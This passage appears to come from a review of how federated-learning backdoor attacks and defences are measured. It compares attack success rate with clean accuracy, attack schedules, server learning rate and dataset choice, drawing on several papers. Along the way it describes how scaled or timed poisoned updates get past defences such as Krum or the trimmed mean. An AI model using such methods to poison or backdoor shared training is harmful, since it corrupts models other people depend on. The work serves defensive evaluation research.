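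The same problem makes RLR hard to judge in the benchmark of Dao and colleagues. With a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, its ASR averaged 11.3% over the last 30 attack rounds, against 58.2% for FedAvg. Its clean accuracy was 27.9%, but that figure comes from a different run, in which the model was trained from scratch, so the two numbers don't show that the defence works by ruining the model. For the ASR, Dao and colleagues started from their converged FedAvg model, trained it under the defence for another 300 rounds, and then began the attack. That model may have been much more accurate.

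There is some evidence that the model was unstable under RLR. The highest ASR on CIFAR-10 with RLR was 100.0% for all five triggers, including the distributed patch, which never exceeded 46.1% under plain FedAvg. Such a peak could come from a model that briefly gave every image the target label, or from a real backdoor that took hold and then faded. Clean accuracy from the same rounds would show which happened, so it is useful to record both numbers every time the model is tested.

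### The accuracy lost to scaled-up updates

If a malicious client scales up its update enough to outweigh the honest ones, the new global model is almost a copy of that client's model. Clean accuracy can then fall steeply, because that model has learned mainly from one client's data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with eight attackers. When the attackers took part repeatedly without scaling, the CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 76.21% and an average ASR of 76.75%. When they took part for 100 rounds and multiplied their updates by 12.5, clean accuracy was 19.71% and average ASR was 8.96%. Scaling ruined both the model and most of its backdoors. The server was using plain FedAvg, but a reader who saw only the low ASR might credit a defence.

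On MNIST, scaling barely reduced clean accuracy, from 97.96% to 97.04%, and average ASR was slightly higher with scaling. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) found a similar contrast between datasets for a patch backdoor without a defence. Accuracy on the original task stayed about the same or improved on a federated version of MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, but fell by up to half on CIFAR-10. An experiment on an easy dataset can therefore fail to show the loss of accuracy that would expose the attacker.

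The reported clean accuracy also depends on when the experimenter measures it. Nguyen and colleagues ran a single-round attack in which one client multiplied its update by 100. Clean accuracy dropped sharply in that round on every dataset. After 100 more rounds of training, it had largely recovered on CIFAR-10, to an average of 78.88%. On Tiny-ImageNet it was 27.54%, about half of the 52.86% that the model reached when one attacker took part repeatedly without scaling. Dao and colleagues saw a smaller drop when they attacked a language model that classifies the sentiment of tweets. Accuracy fell by more than 3 points as the attack began, then gradually returned to normal. A table with only the final accuracy would omit a temporary drop that could have alerted an operator who checked the model every round.

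Chen and colleagues criticise the literature as a whole on related grounds, arguing that a high ASR in the final round is not enough and that experimenters should also report how stable the attack is over time and how much it reduces accuracy. Under more practical conditions, several attacks that had looked strong either became less effective or clearly harmed performance on the main task.

Clean accuracy can also reveal clerical mistakes. In one table, Nguyen and colleagues report clean accuracies of 96.32% for CIFAR-10 and 77.84% for MNIST. Their other results without a defence are mostly near 77% for CIFAR-10 and 97% for MNIST, so the two rows, including their ASRs, are probably swapped.

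### Joining the two numbers

The simplest way to add accuracy to a comparison of ASRs is to report the accuracy drop, in percentage points, from a stated baseline. The drop alone does not show how accurate the model was to begin with. In Fang and Chen's results, Bulyan lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. It lost a larger share of the correct answers on Tiny-ImageNet (24%, compared with 15% on CIFAR-10) because accuracy there was only 37.8% before the defence.

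Mixing percentage points with relative changes makes the comparison even harder. *Defending the Edge* reports that FeRA reduces ASR by 80.29% compared with FLTrust, and in the same sentence gives FeRA's accuracy loss in percentage points. FLTrust's average ASR was 11.02%, so the reduction is about 9 percentage points.

Plotting clean accuracy against ASR lets readers compare defences on both measures. A defence with higher accuracy and lower ASR than another is better on that test, however the reader weighs the two. For example, on CIFAR-100, *Defending the Edge* reports an ASR of 0.35% and an accuracy loss of 1.00 point for FeRA, against 9.47% and 2.38 points for FLTrust. Often neither defence is better on both measures. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* found that RLR was the most effective defence against the backdoor on a federated version of EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters,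 but also did more harm to the original task.

The plot can show clearly when a defence reduces clean accuracy more than it reduces ASR. Nguyen and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to client updates. On CIFAR-10 with eight attackers, average ASR fell by 21 points, from 76.75% to 56.21%, while clean accuracy fell by 35 points, from 76.21% to 41.66%. Less noise would presumably have preserved more accuracy but stopped less of the attack. Each point on the plot represents one setting of a defence, so a fair comparison needs a curve through several settings. Both numbers for a point must also come from the same model in the same round. RLR's 27.9% and 11.3% do not, so plotting them as one point would be misleading.

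Another option is to measure the share of triggered images that the model still labels correctly, sometimes called robust accuracy. A triggered image from outside the target class can receive the target label, its true label or another wrong label. If two defences both have an ASR of 5%, but one model labels 70% of triggered images correctly and the other only 20%, only the first has recovered from the attack. A collapsed CIFAR-10 model that labels every image as a frog has an ASR of zero when the target is a different class, but it labels only 11% of the triggered images correctly.

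This count does not distinguish the error the attacker wanted from any other error. A score of 60% could mean that the model assigned all of the other 40% of images to the target class, or none of them. A patch that covers part of the object can also lower the score of a model that nobody poisoned. It helps to compare the score with clean accuracy on the same 9,000 images without the trigger, and to report ASR as well.

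Robust accuracy does allow a rough calculation of when a defence is worth its cost. Return to the invented example, where clean accuracy under attack is 73% without the defence and 61% with it. Suppose the defence raises the share of triggered images with the right label from 5% to 58%. Let q be the share of all incoming images that carry the trigger. The defence prevents errors on 53% of the triggered images and adds errors on 12% of the others, so it reduces the total number of errors if

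53q > 12(1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 18%. Few attackers would trigger the backdoor that often. Counted by errors alone, this defence would usually do more harm than good. The case for using it depends on errors the attacker chooses being much more harmful than ordinary ones, which may be true of a face-recognition lock and false of a photo album. Neither ASR nor clean accuracy contains that information.

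### Damage to one class

Clean accuracy is an average over classes, so a large loss in one class can look like a small loss overall. If accuracy on CIFAR-10's bird class falls from 74% to 24% and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 5 points. With 62 classes of equal size, the same 50-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, which is less than the apparent noise in the benchmark of Dao and colleagues.

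Per-class accuracy can also miss some of the damage. Suppose the attacker's target is "bird" and the backdoor makes the model give that label to ordinary images slightly too often. A clean model might recognise 740 of the 1,000 birds and also label 260 other images "bird". If the poisoned model still recognises 740 but labels 500 other images "bird", overall accuracy falls by at most 2.4 points and accuracy on birds does not change. Yet the share of "bird" answers that are correct drops from 74% to 60%. A confusion matrix for ordinary images, placed beside the one for triggered images, shows this drop.

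Semantic backdoors are even harder to detect from clean accuracy, because their triggers are ordinary photographs. Even if all 30 of CIFAR-10's green cars were in the test set and the model classified every one as a bird, clean accuracy would fall by at most 0.3 percentage points.

A defence can also harm one class more than others. If only a few clients hold many pictures of a class, their honest updates will look unusual, and a rule that discards unusual updates may remove most of what the model could have learned about that class. To find this damage, the experimenter has to compare the defended and undefended models' accuracy on each class, starting with runs without an attack. An average over clients can hide a similar loss for one client.

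## How often the attacker takes part and when success is measured

ASR and clean accuracy change from round to round, so a reported figure depends on when malicious clients took part and which rounds the experimenter measured. Papers differ on both. When Dao and colleagues switched from repeated attacks to a single-round attack, one defence fell from best of seven to second worst.

### Attack schedules

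In a single-shot attack, the attacker poisons only one round. The attacker usually scales up the poisoned update, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did, so that the backdoor remains after the server averages the updates.

*Beyond Traditional Threats* uses the term "single-shot" more loosely. Each malicious client submits one poisoned update, but there are 14 such clients. On CIFAR-10 the attack starts at round 314 and finishes at round 340, so it seems to last 27 rounds, which fits one malicious client every second round.

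In a fixed-frequency attack, a malicious client takes part once every set number of rounds. *Attack of the Tails* used this schedule, as did Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, one of the 200 clients is malicious and takes part every 10 rounds during the first 200 rounds. The server uses 10 clients per round, so a client chosen at random would take part about once every 20 rounds, half as often as the malicious client.

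In a multi-shot attack, the attacker poisons training repeatedly within an attack window. In the random version, also called a fixed-pool attack, the attacker controls a fixed set of clients and can act only when the server randomly selects them. Dao and colleagues use this version for their main results. Other experiments guarantee that the attacker takes part. According to *Beyond Traditional Threats*, when Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed trigger, they selected malicious clients first and filled the remaining places at random. Dao and colleagues found the distributed trigger much less effective under random selection.

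These schedules deliver very different numbers of poisoned updates to the server. The fixed-frequency attack above delivers 20 in 200 rounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues also ran fixed-pool attacks with at least 5% of clients malicious, which would deliver about 100 in the same number of rounds. The 300-round attack of Dao and colleagues delivers about 300.

Even the number of poisoned updates is an imperfect measure of effort, because malicious clients may train differently from honest ones. On MNIST, *Beyond Traditional Threats* has malicious clients make ten passes over their data while honest clients make one. Wang, Wang and colleagues use two passes for malicious clients and 12 for honest ones, but set the malicious clients' learning rate five times as high.

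### Early and late attacks

Single-shot attacks depend heavily on when they start, and the averaging formula shows why. Suppose m clients take part with equal weights, the server learning rate is η, and one malicious client wants the next global model to equal its own model x. It submits the current model w plus m/η times the difference x − w. The server then computes

w(next) = x + (η/m) · Σ (wᵢ − w)

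where the sum covers only the honest clients. The global model becomes the attacker's model plus whatever the honest clients contributed. Because honest updates increasingly cancel one another as training converges, a late attack leaves x almost undisturbed, while an attack in the first rounds may produce something far from the model the attacker trained.

When the attack starts also affects how long the backdoor lasts. Honest training changes a model that is still learning more than one that has converged, so a backdoor planted early has more chances to fade. A long-lived backdoor in a converged model is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would last in a model that is still learning.

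An attack that starts early can still succeed. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a fixed-frequency attack over the first 200 rounds, and their own trigger-optimising method reached an ASR of 95.71% on non-IID CIFAR-10. A late start is reasonable for modelling an attack on a mature system that is still being updated, while an early start suits an attacker who is present from launch. A paper should state the starting round and the clean accuracy at that point, because the meaning of "after convergence" can vary between datasets.

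### The arithmetic of random selection

Suppose N clients include M malicious ones and the server draws m different clients each round. The probability of drawing exactly k malicious clients is

P(k) = C(M, k) · C(N − M, m − k) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and 10 drawn per round, the results are as follows.

| Malicious clients drawn | Share of rounds (%) |
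|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0 |
| 1 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 5.2 |
| 4 or more | 0.8 |

Each round includes one malicious client on average, but only about two rounds in five include exactly one. A 300-round window has a slightly better than even chance of containing five consecutive rounds with no malicious client.

Over the whole window, the expected total is 300 poisoned updates with a standard deviation of about 16, so the total varies relatively little between runs. Over the last 30 rounds, the expected total is 30 and the standard deviation is about 5, so one run may contain 20 poisoned updates and another 40. An ASR averaged over those rounds also varies somewhat as a result.

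Chen and colleagues use two calculations to argue that many attack papers assume too much participation by the attacker. The first concerns an attack that needs at least four malicious clients in a round. With 100 clients and 10 drawn per round, they calculate that the attacker must compromise at least 71 to have a 99% chance of getting that many. That figure is correct if the server can draw the same client twice. If it draws 10 different clients, as servers normally do, the attacker needs 69.

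The correction hardly changes their point, but the 99% requirement is strict. An attacker with 40 clients would have an average of four per round, and at least four in about 63% of rounds. An attacker with 10 clients would have at least four in fewer than 1% of rounds. An attack that needs four malicious clients in the same round is therefore implausible at the small scale Chen and colleagues consider realistic, but an attacker who can tolerate some failed rounds needs far fewer than 69 clients.

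The second calculation concerns an attack lasting five consecutive rounds. Chen and colleagues put the chance at 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if the server draws 10% of clients each round, and call it almost impossible. But this is the chance that the server draws one specific client in all five rounds. An attacker with 10 of the 100 clients needs the server to draw only one of them each round. The chance that it draws at least one is 67.0% per round, so the chance that it does so five times in a row is 0.670⁵, or about 13%. Such a run is almost certain to occur somewhere in a 300-round window.

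The small probability does apply if the server has to select the same client every time. The server is also unlikely to select several particular clients in the same round. If an attacker has exactly four clients, each with one fragment of a distributed trigger, the server will select all four together in about one round in 18,700. A test that forces them to appear together therefore gives the attacker an advantage that random selection would almost never provide.

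### Measures over time

Each test round gives one ASR, and papers reduce the resulting curve to a few numbers in different ways.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Final-round ASR | ASR after the last round of training |
| Mean ASR | Average over all rounds, or all attack rounds |
| Highest ASR | Largest value in any round |
| Late-attack average | Average over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack |
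| ASR-t | ASR t rounds after the attack ends |
| Lifespan | Rounds after the attack for which ASR stays above a threshold, usually 50% |
| Last-tenth mean and spread | Mean and standard deviation over the last 10% of training |

Final-round ASR is simple but vulnerable to chance. If ASR alternates between 40% and 100%, the result depends on whether training stops after an odd or an even round. Averaging removes that problem, but an average over the whole attack penalises backdoors that take time to learn. If ASR climbs steadily from 0 to 100% over 300 rounds, its mean is 50%, while the average over the last 30 rounds is about 95%. Dao and colleagues prefer the late-attack average for this reason.

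They also report the highest ASR, as an upper limit on what the attack achieved. This peak is useful to an operator who might release the model after any round. But it favors attacks whose ASR fluctuates, and it tends to increase with the number of rounds tested, because more rounds give more chances of an unusually high value.

Chen and colleagues propose the last-tenth mean and spread, which they call backdoor specificity accuracy (BSA) and backdoor specificity variance (BSV). For n rounds in the last tenth of training,

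BSA = (1/n) · Σ ASRₜ

BSV = √[(1/n) · Σ (ASRₜ − BSA)²]

The square root makes BSV a standard deviation rather than a variance, so it is expressed in percentage points. The alternating example has a BSA of 70% and a BSV of 30 points, while a backdoor with a steady ASR of 70% has the same BSA but a BSV of zero.

The published formula contains a small error. For 100 rounds of training, it adds the 11 values from round 90 to round 100 but divides by 10, so a steady ASR of 90% would come out as 99%. The code may well compute the average correctly, and the error shrinks as training gets longer.

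Chen and colleagues found that some attacks with a competitive mean also had a large BSV, especially on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and two tabular datasets. Wang, Wang and colleagues saw heavy fluctuations when they ran existing attacks against Krum, a defence that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Such swings are to be expected when a single client's update can determine the next global model.

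Measurements taken during an attack don't show how long the backdoor lasts once the attack stops. *Neurotoxin*, which introduced the attack of that name, argues that durability matters because an attacker who controls only a few devices may take part only for a limited time, and because the server's operator may retrain the model on trusted devices as a defence.

*Beyond Traditional Threats* shows that the time of measurement can change how two attacks compare. The paper tests its own attack, which combines trigger fragments in many ways, against the ordinary distributed trigger. On MNIST, both have success rates above 99.7% when the attack ends, but after 120 more rounds the new attack is at 99.52% and the distributed trigger at 64.64%. On CIFAR-10, both are near 95% when the attack ends and later fall to 79.52% and 70.72%, respectively.

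Lifespan would not distinguish them on MNIST either, at least within those 120 rounds, because both stay above 50%. A threshold conveniently reduces a curve to one number, but that number doesn't show how the curve behaves above or below the threshold.

In the text experiments of Dao and colleagues, ASR was still above 95% when testing stopped 200 rounds after the attack, so the backdoor's lifespan is at least 200 rounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that their backdoor remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 under the defence FLAME. Dao and colleagues test for 300 rounds after an image attack, which would be too short to measure the lifespan of such a backdoor.

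How clients train the model also affects the backdoor's lifespan. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) examines federated fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices sets how many independent directions of change they allow. For an optimally injected backdoor, a lower rank gave a longer lifespan. The condition matters, since a poorly injected backdoor may have a short lifespan only because it started out weak.

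### How the measure changes the verdict

Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for a fixed patch show how much these measures can differ. The first three columns of results come from the 300-round attack with random selection. The last column gives the late-attack average for a single-shot attack with scaled updates.

| Server's method | Multi-shot: late-attack average (%) | Multi-shot: highest ASR (%) | Multi-shot: lifespan (rounds) | Single-shot: late-attack average (%) |
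|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 6 | 49.8 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 95.9 | 70 | 23.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 0 | 75.8 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 99.6 | 30 | 100.0 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 100.0 | 97 | 0.0 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 59.4 | 127 | 0.0 |

FedAvg and the median have almost the same late-attack average, 58.2% and 59.5%, so the median offers no protection by that measure. It appears very effective when judged by lifespan, because the backdoor lasts 6 rounds with the median and 263 with FedAvg. It is worse than no defence when judged by the highest ASR, which is 90.9% with the median and 70.5% with FedAvg.

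The median offers no protection if the attacker can stay indefinitely, but it helps a great deal if the attacker leaves and the operator waits before releasing the model. The peak attack success rate matters for an operator who releases a new model every round.

RFA, which replaces the average with a geometric median, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold all show the same conflict. With each of them, the late-attack average is higher than with undefended FedAvg, but the backdoor's lifespan is much shorter.

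RLR's results are stranger, with a late-attack average ASR of 11.3%, a peak of 100% and a lifespan of 97 rounds. The problem is clearer in an edge-case attack on the same dataset, where the average is 2.8% and the lifespan is 133 rounds. An average of 2.8% over 30 rounds means ASR exceeded 50% in at most one of them, yet it exceeded 50% in 133 rounds after the attack ended, when every client was honest.

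A backdoor that honest training is gradually erasing does not behave this way, so the ASR must have jumped at least once after the attackers left. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that the model sometimes gave almost every image the target label. Such jumps also make the definition of lifespan ambiguous, because one experimenter may stop counting at the first round below 50%, while another also counts every later round above it. The two counts agree if the ASR declines smoothly, but they can differ by a hundred rounds or more if it swings up and down.

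### How the schedule reorders defences

Krum has the lowest average ASR in the table under the multi-shot attack, at 5.1%, but its average rises to 75.8% under the single-shot attack, where only FoolsGold has a higher average among the defences. The trimmed mean's average falls from 82.6% under the multi-shot attack to 0.8% under the single-shot attack. If a paper tested only one schedule, the choice of schedule could determine which of these two defences it recommended.

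In the single-shot attack, scaling makes the malicious values extreme, so the trimmed mean discards them. In the multi-shot attack, the malicious client does not scale its update and trains mostly on clean images, so its values mostly fall within the range of the honest clients' values and the server keeps them. The median also excludes extreme values, but it reduced the single-shot ASR only to 49.8%.

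Norm clipping brings the single-shot ASR to 0.0% by undoing the attacker's enlargement of its update, but it does little against repeated updates of normal size. RLR, introduced in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, also brings the single-shot ASR to 0.0%. It looks only at the signs of the clients' updates. Multiplying an update by 100 does not change its signs, so a scaled update gets no more votes than any other.

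Krum's reversal is harder to explain. In the multi-shot attack, usually at most one of the ten updates is malicious, and Krum tends to pick an honest one. For the single-shot attack, Dao and colleagues suggest that the scaled updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum chooses one of them.

That explanation requires several malicious clients in the same round, because a lone scaled update would be far from all the others. In its standard form, Krum scores each update by its distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number the server assumes are malicious. With ten updates and f = 3, Krum uses five neighbours, so it would take six nearly identical malicious updates for Krum to choose one based on closeness alone. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, selecting ten at random would include six or more malicious clients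 in about one round in 31,000. Either the single-shot test placed many attackers in one round, or another feature of the setup made Krum choose a malicious update.

In a comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, apparently on CIFAR-10, malicious clients multiplied their updates by 10. ASR was 100% without a defence and 9.74% under Krum, so Krum rejected the scaled updates in that test. The same attack still reached 100% against the median, whereas the single-shot attack of Dao and colleagues reached 49.8%. Scaling alone therefore does not determine which defence works.

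The Krum result also does not hold on handwritten characters, where Dao and colleagues report an ASR for Krum of 0.2% in the multi-shot attack and 0.6% in the single-shot attack. The trimmed mean's ASR again falls, from 85.6% in the multi-shot attack to 0.5% in the single-shot attack, and RFA's falls from 99.4% to 0.5%. There is fairly strong evidence that scaled single-shot attacks make averaging rules that discount extreme values look more robust than they are. The evidence that these attacks defeat Krum is weaker, because it comes from one dataset and an attack round of uncertain composition.

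### The server's learning rate

The server learning rate η changes how quickly all of this happens. With equal weights, the averaging formula becomes

w(next) = (1 − η) · w + η · (average of the returned models)

At η = 0.1, the server moves the model a tenth of the way towards the new average in each round. This reduces the effect per round of both the poisoned updates and the honest updates that later remove the backdoor.

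As a rough example, suppose that at η = 1, honest training removes 10% of the remaining backdoor in each round, so half of it is gone after about 7 rounds. At η = 0.1, each round removes about 1%, and halving the backdoor takes about 69 rounds. Real networks are less regular, and ASR does not fall in proportion to the change in weights. But the example explains why a low rate gave Dao and colleagues a slower rise in ASR during the attack and a longer lifespan afterwards.

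A backdoor's lifespan in rounds is hard to interpret without the server learning rate η, and so is the length of the attack window. Three hundred rounds at η = 0.1 move the model roughly as far as 30 rounds at η = 1, so a test at the lower rate may end while the backdoor is still growing.

A difference in server rate could explain part of the contrast between FedAvg and the median. FedAvg and norm clipping have low peaks and long lifespans, as expected at a low server rate. The median, trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold have high peaks and short lifespans, as expected if the server applied the full update each round. Dao and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for the defences that have this setting. If FedAvg also ran at 0.1 and the median did not, the difference between their lifespans of 263 and 6 rounds would partly reflect step size. Running FedAvg at both rates and comparing the results with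 the median would settle the question.

The first version of their paper recommends a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise between resisting the attack and recovering from it. That recommendation is based on runs with a fixed patch, and the best compromise depends on how long the attacker stays. A low rate limits the initial damage from a brief attack, but any backdoor that gets in takes longer to fade. If the attacker never leaves, a low rate mainly delays the attack's success.

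*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* found, by analysis and experiment, that honest clients' learning rate, batch size and number of passes over their data also significantly affect ASR. It criticises security papers for choosing these settings ad hoc, which often makes attacks look stronger and defences weaker. If an attack paper carefully tunes the malicious clients but leaves the honest ones at arbitrary settings, its reported ASR may partly reflect poor training by the honest clients.

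## What MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 each test

An attack's ASR also depends on the dataset. In Dao and colleagues' multi-shot tests, the edge-case attack averaged an ASR of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on FEMNIST. Most federated backdoor papers use one or more of MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ in image content, number of classes and whether the data come already divided among clients.

### The three datasets

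Yann LeCun and colleagues assembled MNIST in the 1990s from digits that American census workers and high-school students had written on forms. They scaled the digits to a common size and centred them, so the edges of an image are almost always blank. The classes are nearly equal in size, ranging in the test set from 892 fives to 1,135 ones. The ASR of an all-to-one attack is therefore measured on 8,865 to 9,108 images, depending on the target class.

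CIFAR-10 dates from 2009 and consists of colour photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The objects appear at different angles and against different backgrounds, which makes them much harder to classify than centred digits.

*LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018) introduced FEMNIST as part of a set of benchmarks for federated learning. FEMNIST groups the images in Extended MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits and letters, by writer, so that each writer becomes a client.

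| | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 28×28, grey | 28×28, grey | 32×32, colour |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Classes | 10 | 62 | 10 |
| Training and test images | 60,000 and 10,000 | Depends on version | 50,000 and 10,000 |
| Class sizes | Nearly equal | Very unequal | Equal |
| Division among clients | Artificial | By writer | Artificial |
| Usual network | LeNet or similar | LeNet or ResNet-18 | ResNet or VGG |
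| Typical clean accuracy | 97–98% | About 75% | 72–77% |

Caldas and colleagues obtained 74.72% accuracy on FEMNIST with FedAvg. This is close to typical results on CIFAR-10, but the two tasks are hard for different reasons. FEMNIST has separate classes for the digit 0, the capital O and the lowercase o, which even people often cannot tell apart without context. A clean model may label many capital Os as zeros, so a one-to-one attack from O to 0 could show a high ASR even on an unpoisoned model.

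The networks also differ greatly in size. A classic LeNet has about 60,000 weights and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. Khan et al. and Lycklama et al. use a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, which is about 40 times smaller than a ResNet-18 despite the higher number in its name.

Caldas and colleagues object that artificial divisions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 do not model a federated system realistically. FEMNIST is more realistic in that each client has its own handwriting. However, its images come from paper forms rather than a federated system, and its writers contributed fairly similar numbers of them, averaging 227 each with a standard deviation of 89, or 39% of the average. For the Reddit comments in the same benchmark, the standard deviation is 185% of the average.

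### Versions of FEMNIST

Papers that report results on "FEMNIST" may have used different versions of the dataset. The original has 805,263 images from 3,550 writers. TensorFlow Federated, Google's library for simulating federated learning, supplies two other versions. The documentation for its loading function, *tff.simulation.datasets.emnist.load_data*, gives their sizes.

| Version | Writers | Classes | Images |
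|---|---|---|---|
| LEAF | 3,550 | 62 | 805,263 |
| TensorFlow, all characters | 3,400 | 62 | 671,585 training, 77,483 test |
| TensorFlow, digits only | 3,383 | 10 | 341,873 training, 40,832 test |

TensorFlow's dataset is derived from LEAF's but has 150 fewer writers and 56,195 fewer images. TensorFlow documents only one exclusion, of writers with fewer than two images, which could account for at most 150 of the missing images.

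Dao and colleagues give LEAF's figures for FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues describe the dataset as 671,585 images from 3,400 clients, which matches the training part of TensorFlow's full version, and they train on 300 of those clients. Lycklama and colleagues classify digits with 3,383 clients, so they use the digits-only version. Chen and colleagues use 100 clients but do not explain how they selected or combined the writers.

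Results on the digits-only version of FEMNIST are closer to MNIST results than to those on the full 62-class version. The model never has to distinguish a 0 from an O, so both clean accuracy and the clean-model baseline will differ from those on the full version.

Even in the full version of FEMNIST, digits make up about 51% of TensorFlow's images, though they are only 10 of the 62 classes. An average digit therefore has more than five times as many images as an average letter. If the target class is a letter, a backdoor that works on every digit and no letters would have an ASR of about 50%.

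The effect of wrongly counting target-class images as successes also depends on class size. With 62 equal classes, the mistake added about 1.5 points to the attack success rate. With the real class sizes, it adds about 4.6 points if the target is an average digit and about 0.8 if it is an average letter.

The number of clients in each round determines how much influence one attacker has. Khan and colleagues include all 300 of their clients in every round, so a malicious client supplies one update in 300. A malicious client supplies one update in 30 in the experiments of Dao and colleagues and of Lycklama and colleagues, and one in 10 in those of Chen and colleagues.

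The test images may also be easier in some versions. TensorFlow's version splits each writer's images between the training and test sets, so the model is tested on writers whose handwriting it has already seen. Holding out whole writers would test the model on unfamiliar handwriting and would probably lower clean accuracy.

TensorFlow's images also have black strokes (0.0) on a white background (1.0), whereas MNIST usually has white strokes on black. A white patch that stands out in the corner of an MNIST digit changes nothing in a blank corner of a TensorFlow image. The malicious client would then be training on ordinary images with wrong labels, and the measured ASR would be little more than the model's error rate. An experimenter who reuses code written for MNIST could easily mistake the low ASR for evidence that the model is robust.

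### Trigger size

Dao and colleagues choose the size of the patch to suit the size of the image.

| Dataset | Patch | Image | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 4×4 | 28×28 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5×5 | 32×32 | 2.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10×10 | 64×64 | 2.4% |

The share of the image covered by the patch is therefore about a fifth larger for CIFAR-10 than for FEMNIST. Using the same patch size for both would have made the difference bigger, since a 5×5 patch covers 3.2% of a FEMNIST image.

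Even with equal shares, triggers aren't equally easy to learn on every dataset. In a typical MNIST digit, only about 150 of the 784 pixels are lit. A white 4×4 patch in the corner adds 16 more, about a tenth as many, in a place where ordinary digits have none. In a photograph, a patch is harder to distinguish because the surrounding colours and textures may resemble it, and it may hide part of the object.

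Colour also matters if the attacker optimises the patch. A 4×4 grey patch has 16 values to adjust, while a 5×5 colour patch has 75 because each pixel has three channels. That is almost five times as many values, although the colour patch covers only slightly more of the image.

### Whether MNIST resists backdoors

Khan and colleagues call MNIST "intrinsically robust". They argue that a test on an easy dataset cannot show whether a defence works if the attack would do little damage there without it. They surveyed 50 papers on defences and report in their abstract that about 30% tested solely on MNIST. In the body they give the same share but do not say that those papers used no other dataset. Only 20% used FEMNIST.

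Their main evidence comes from an untargeted attack on a server using the trimmed mean, with 20% of clients malicious. When clients trained with FedAvg, accuracy on MNIST fell by less than 1%, while the loss on CIFAR-10 was as high as 50%. (Elsewhere they describe a fall on MNIST from 98% to 96%.)

The result depends on the training method as well as the dataset. FedSGD is a slower alternative to FedAvg in which each client computes one gradient per round instead of training for several steps. When Khan and colleagues used FedSGD on MNIST, the untargeted attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, so models trained on MNIST are not always robust to such attacks.

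The experiments provide even less evidence about backdoors, because Khan and colleagues tested only attacks that aim to reduce overall accuracy. On MNIST, such an attack has to stop the model from learning an easy task. A backdoor attack can leave that task alone and teach the model one more rule, which is easy to learn when the trigger is a bright patch in a blank corner of the image.

Backdoors often succeed on MNIST, where *Beyond Traditional Threats* reported near-perfect success rates. When Lycklama and colleagues placed one malicious client in every round, the backdoor reached more than 95% accuracy on the federated digits and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. However, the targets differed, as the attacker wanted the model to read sevens as ones in the first case and to classify green cars as birds in the second.

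Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BapFL*, attacked a personalised system in which clients share most of the network but keep their own final layers. Two of the 50 clients were malicious and took part in every round once the attack began. The attack success rate was 94.21% on MNIST, 80.93% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.89% on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to compare with the others because the network was different and the attacker poisoned only 5 images per batch of 64, instead of 20. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments are easier to compare because they used the same network, image size and number of poisoned images per batch, although training on Fashion-MNIST lasted longer. The ASR was 13 points higher on MNIST, the easier dataset.

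That ordering did not hold for every attack. When Ye and colleagues used five malicious clients that scaled up their updates, the ASR was 56.78% on MNIST and 66.20% on Fashion-MNIST. A simpler attack, ordinary data poisoning with two malicious clients, reached only 14.36% on MNIST, which they attribute to the clients' separate final layers rather than to the dataset.

An undefended model often learns backdoors on MNIST almost perfectly, so the evidence does not support calling the dataset intrinsically robust to them. Khan and colleagues suggest that honest updates on MNIST are so similar that malicious ones stand out, which would make a detector look better than it is. In their tests, FLDetector caught every malicious client on MNIST and none on FEMNIST. Those tests used untargeted attacks, but the same problem may affect tests of backdoor defences.

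Ye and colleagues found that Multi-Krum lowered the ASR of their attack on MNIST from 94.21% to 9.18%, but a modified version of the attack raised it to 70.60%. They tested defences only on MNIST, so the results do not show whether Multi-Krum would do as well on harder images. Testing on MNIST can give good evidence that a defence has failed, but only weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

### The same attacks on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST

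Dao and colleagues ran five attacks on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. These are the results for FedAvg, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 ASR (%) | FEMNIST ASR (%) | CIFAR-10 lifespan (rounds) | FEMNIST lifespan (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 65.2 | 263 | 48 |
| Distributed patch | 37.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge-case images | 46.6 | 91.6 | 0 | 198 |
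| Optimised patch (A3FL) | 96.9 | 60.1 | 299 | 40 |
| Generated trigger (IBA) | 100.0 | 97.6 | 299 | 299 |

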